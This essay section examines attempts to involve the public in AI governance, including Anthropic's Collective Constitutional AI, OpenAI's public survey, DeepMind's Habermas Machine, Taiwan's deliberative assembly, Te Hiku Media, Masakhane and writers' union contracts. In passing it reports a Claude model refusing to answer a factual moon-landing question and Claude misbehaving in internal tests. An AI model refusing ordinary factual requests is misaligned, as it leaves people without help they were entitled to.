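Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a document about how they should behave. In 2023 this was a list of principles. During training, a model wrote pairs of answers, an AI system judged which answer better fitted a principle, and the model learned to prefer such answers. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried the same method with principles from the public. Divya Siddarth helped run the experiment. The essay against general intelligence by Siddarth and colleagues had called for this kind of participation.

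For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't select people by race, and they left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial without that filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, which left 275 statements.

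To choose among these statements, the researchers used a program that sorted participants into two groups by their votes, one nearly twice as large as the other. The program then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 73 per cent of all participants agreed with it, but it scored only 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff at about 0.72.

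The multiplication in this process gives each group something close to a veto, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe it as a kind of majority rule. But the near-veto protects only minorities large enough to form a group. People with a rare disability would have to rely on everyone else's goodwill. In this case they had it, and a principle about accessibility for people with disabilities passed.

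The method also filters out proposals that people disagree about. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, participants proposed that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and also that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither proposal won enough support from both groups. A constitution chosen this way will therefore contain little about the disputes that divide liberals from anti-capitalists.

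The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public cared more about impartiality and accessibility. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a test made up of questions about people that can't be answered from the information given. But people who compared the models' answers found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless. It scored 22 points higher on a scale like the one used to rate chess players, so it would win about 53 comparisons in 100.

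The public's model was also slightly worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, whether conservative or liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the public's request for impartiality made the model less representative of public opinion. The model answered factual questions more readily, however, and explained at length why the moon landing was real, whereas the standard model refused to answer.

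The results show that a company can use the public's principles without making a model less capable, and that doing so may reduce bias. A speaker in a transcript published by PDIS, a Taiwanese government office for digital innovation, claims that the constitution by Anthropic's top researchers "pales in comparison" with the people's, but the results don't support that. The researchers who compared the models had no direct way to test whether either one followed its constitution, and they didn't study how the models affected their users.

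### What the companies did with the advice

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

In January 2026 the company replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a much longer document that explains its reasons. It lists five people at Anthropic as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outsiders among the people thanked for reviewing it, two of them Catholic clergy. The law professor Gilad Abiri, in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), complains that the document doesn't mention the experiment and that the company ignored its own evidence. The disability principle shows that the company had not always ignored that evidence, and the new document may reflect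 lessons from the experiment without citing it. But the thousand Americans had no part in writing the new constitution, though nobody had promised them a role.

There is a reason besides reluctance to share control for not writing the new constitution this way. Participants had voted on each principle separately, and Huang and colleagues left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. The new constitution is largely about such conflicts, and nobody can assemble a long, connected argument from 95 separately approved sentences. A company could still ask a citizens' panel to spend several weekends on a draft, or to vote on the hardest choices in it.

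OpenAI's public consultation was more directly connected to its rules. In 2025 the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of several sensitive questions. They didn't read the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). A reasoning model ranked the same answers by the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed with the model most about political, sexual and graphic content and about criticism of conspiracy theories.

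The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how well the Spec reflects people's preferences. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings might match people's even where the Spec is vague. OpenAI's staff then decided which changes to make, and they didn't ask participants whether the proposed rules matched what the participants had meant. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

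The company had some good reasons to keep the final decision. Participants judged single answers, so somebody who saw no harm in one piece of tailored political writing had not considered how a million such pieces might affect an election. This limitation is also a reason to give participants more information and time. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI says it is still investing in this work.

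Anthropic has consulted more people since its experiment, but it hasn't given them a vote, and it still chooses whom to ask and which ideas to try. In March 2026 it published the results of interviews with nearly 81,000 users about their hopes and fears for AI, and it states on its *Societal Impacts* page that it acts on such research. It has also met scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes an idea from one of these meetings, that people behave better when they can turn to a mentor. Researchers gave Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments, and Claude misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests. Advice from a few people with relevant knowledge can evidently change a system, perhaps more than a large survey does.

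Even a constitution written entirely by the public would have limited reach. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not some models it builds for specialised uses. Abiri points out that when the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic relied on its contract to resist. The company refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. Abiri credits the company for resisting but thinks legislatures should decide such questions.

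### Agreement and authority

Surveys collect opinions that people already have, whereas deliberation lets people hear each other's reasons first. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* on a program they had built to help people deliberate. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the Frankfurt School who based democratic legitimacy on free discussion.

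In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, each member of a small group wrote down an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members saw the statement with the best predicted support across the group, criticised it, and received a revised version. Participants preferred the AI-written statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The mediators were not professionals, and 56 per cent is not far from an even split. But a system that matches an ordinary mediator is still useful if a city wants to run a thousand discussions at once.

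A cheaper mediator doesn't remove the main limit on participation, which is that people still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save people time, but they would give up part of the value of deliberation, since people may change their minds by talking to each other.

The program doesn't inform participants either. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it on the assumption that they already know about the issue, so if they share a false belief, their joint statement may include it. "Agreement" is also too strong a word for the result. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026),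 Volpe thinks it is a mistake to optimise for consensus at all, and denies that Habermas thought deliberation should aim at it. A clear account of what people disagree about may be more useful to them when they vote or negotiate.

If the bank's managers and the applicants it refused all agree that the bank should explain every refusal, the applicants still depend on the managers to do so. Agreement changes who holds power only if someone is required to act on it, or if it lets people do together what they couldn't do alone, such as moving their savings to a credit union. Tessler and colleagues tested neither possibility, because no decision depended on what their groups agreed.

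Taiwan used public deliberation to inform legislation. By early 2024, fraudsters were using AI-generated videos of famous people to advertise fake investments online. The digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers to invite people to discuss the problem. In March, about 450 volunteers, chosen to resemble the population, met online in groups of about ten. They strongly supported requiring platforms to verify who pays for advertisements and holding platforms liable for losses if they don't. In July the legislature passed a fraud law with similar rules.

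Audrey Tang, who was digital minister at the time of the assembly, has since said that fake celebrity advertisements fell by more than 90 per cent. That before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from other changes, and Tang has a reason to present the project favourably. The assembly's influence is also uncertain, because a government facing angry fraud victims might have passed the law anyway. But the participants' proposals became binding on Meta and Google within four months, which no survey by an AI company has achieved. Meta's first fine, in 2025, was NT$1 million, or about $33,000. A company of that size can easily treat such a fine as a business expense, as Ericson and colleagues warned.

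### Who owns the recordings

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five Māori tribes. In 2018 it wanted software that could transcribe its archive recordings of elderly native speakers, so it asked people to read phrases aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Commercial companies had shown little interest in a language with so few speakers, and would have struggled to get this kind of help.

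Te Hiku turned down an American company that wanted such recordings. It also decided not to make them freely available, because large companies were better placed than Māori speakers to profit from open data. It wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the data on behalf of the people it came from, and anyone who wants to use it must ask and return benefits to those people. This is a much stronger form of ownership than a vote on principles, and it puts into practice the decolonial demand that people be able to refuse a system.

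Nvidia reports that Te Hiku's model transcribes te reo Māori with 92 per cent accuracy, and speech that combines te reo and English with 82 per cent. Te Hiku used Nvidia's chips and free software, so the company has an interest in reporting good results, and the figures don't show whether more people now speak the language. Te Hiku has used the technology on its archive and in an app that helps learners with pronunciation.

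In 2019 the New Zealand government granted Te Hiku's project NZ$13 million over seven years. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend that much on computing in about two hours. Te Hiku doesn't need to match that spending, because building a good speech model for one language is a far smaller task than building a general model. But it depends on a public grant and on American chips. Its licence also binds only people who get the data from Te Hiku. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper on more than 1,300 hours of te reo audio from the internet, and Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked the Māori.

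Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers who work on African languages, instead publishes most of what it makes, and its members decide what to work on. In 2020 dozens of them, some without formal training in the field, published translation tests for more than 30 languages. Later they collected a few thousand translated news sentences in each of 16 languages, and found that the best way to use them was to adjust large models already trained on other text. A small amount of careful work by speakers therefore improved translation a lot, but it relied on models made by companies such as Google and Meta.

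Masakhane has also depended on others for text and money. Much of its early material came from translations by the Jehovah's Witnesses, who refused when members later asked for permission. Google has given the network's language hub $3 million, though this doesn't prove that Google chooses what Masakhane studies. Speakers of neglected languages benefit from tools that wouldn't otherwise exist, but anyone can use open data, including the companies whose dominance it was meant to reduce. Masakhane reaches more people than Te Hiku but keeps less control. Neither could have trained a leading language model.

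### What unions won

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, had more power than any of these groups because its members could stop work. About 11,500 of them went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the agreement that followed, a studio can't require a writer to use AI and must tell her if it gives her AI-generated material. Such material doesn't count as a writer's work, so a studio can't have a program write a draft and then pay a person a lower fee for rewriting it. A writer may use AI if the studio consents.

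The writers' agreement preserved the Guild's right to argue that training AI on their scripts is unlawful, but it didn't ban such training. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for use in AI-generated videos. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices, but the Guild protested that it gave away the value of what writers had created.

The agreement protected pay and credit better than it protected jobs. By the Guild's count, television writing jobs fell by 42 per cent in the season after the strike's effects first appeared, mostly because of the strike and because studios were making fewer shows. The agreement ran only until 1 May 2026, when writers had to bargain over AI again with studios that had access to much better software than in 2023.

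Other unions have won related terms. In 2023 Las Vegas hotel workers threatened to strike just before a Formula 1 race, and they won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their jobs. Video game performers accepted a contract in July 2025 after a strike of nearly a year. Companies now need a performer's consent to make a digital copy of her, and she can suspend that consent during a strike, which prevents the company from replacing her with the copy.

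These agreements came from workers who were hard to replace at the time. Kenya's data workers have organised too, but they are much easier to replace. If AI reaches the point that Kulveit and colleagues fear, the writers' position will resemble that of the data workers.

### Cosmetic participation

| Attempt | What participants could do | What changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective Constitutional AI** | Advise | A research model, and one principle in a product | No continuing role |
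| **OpenAI's survey** | Advise | Some rules | OpenAI says the work continues |
| **Habermas Machine** | Agree on statements | Opinions within groups | No, it was an experiment |
| **Taiwan's assembly** | Advise a legislature | A law on advertisements | The law did |
| **Te Hiku Media** | Own and decide | A language gained speech technology | Yes, with public money |
| **Masakhane** | Decide and share | Data and tests for many languages | Yes, with grants |
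| **Writers Guild** | Bargain | Limits on how studios use AI | Until 2026, then only if renewed |

Participants did more than advise when they could withhold something the organisers needed, such as their labour or their recordings. The thousand Americans had nothing that Anthropic needed, so if they had objected to the result, the company could have paid another thousand people to replace them.

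Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look fair. Many people take part in AI without knowing it. For instance, solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots can provide free training data. Others answer a survey once and never hear what came of it. Sloane and colleagues want designers to pay for such work and build long-term relationships with the people affected.

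Abeba Birhane, William Isaac and colleagues make a related distinction in *Power to the People?* (2022), which uses both Te Hiku and Masakhane as examples. A company can include people in a data set without letting them participate in any decision about it. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Aziz Huq explores issues of AI alignment*, Huq, another law professor, objects that even the vocabulary can mislead, because companies borrow words such as "constitution" and "oversight" from public life without the mechanisms that made them meaningful. He allows that the companies may be sincere. An article on the legal website Lawfare names one missing mechanism, an independent body that settles disputes about what an AI constitution means.

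The charge of being cosmetic fits some cases better than others. Huang and colleagues published their data, warned against treating their sample as the will of the American public, and said they had not dealt with how companies are governed. An experiment that admits its limits isn't cosmetic, though it becomes so if a company later cites it as evidence that the public shapes its products.

### Slow, unrepresentative or captured

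Other people worry that collective control would be too strong, and might slow down useful work or hand decisions to whoever has time for meetings. Facebook tried a form of collective control before the AI boom. From 2009 its users could vote on changes to its rules, but a vote bound the company only if 30 per cent of them took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, nearly nine in ten of them against changes that included ending the votes. Turnout was less than 0.1 per cent of a billion users, and Facebook ended the votes. One can blame the users' indifference, or a threshold that the company must have known they would never reach.

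Random selection deals with much of this problem, because a campaign can flood an open vote with supporters but can't easily pack a panel drawn from 200,000 phone numbers. Taiwan's assembly also shows that deliberation needn't be slow. But the organisers choose the question, the briefing and the moderators, so they can still steer the outcome. A representative panel may also include too few of the people who know most about the system being discussed. If a credit score harms 3 per cent of a town's residents, a panel of a hundred will include about three of them.

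Unions and community owners have a different weakness, because they represent only their members. The Writers Guild has no duty to viewers who might enjoy cheaper films, or to people who hope to become writers. Te Hiku answers to its tribes, and a Māori family elsewhere in New Zealand might want different terms. More money wouldn't remove this weakness, the limits on people's attention, or the tendency of consensus to leave out the hardest questions, because all three are inherent in the collective approach.

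More money would fix other failures. With it, Huang and colleagues could have recruited people in many countries and given them time to discuss their proposals. OpenAI could have gone back to its participants with the final rules and accepted people who don't read English. Te Hiku and Masakhane could do more with their own computers, and open-weight models already save them part of the expense.

*Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) suggests that participatory approaches remain on the margins partly because they lack concrete methods that fit into existing institutions. But Anthropic had a method that worked and plenty of money, and it still kept the decision for itself, so a lack of methods can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic may have been right to do so if the public would have chosen badly, but the experiment gave no sign of that. A company could test this by promising in advance to adopt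 a panel's decision on one disputed rule, and publishing its reasons if it broke the promise.
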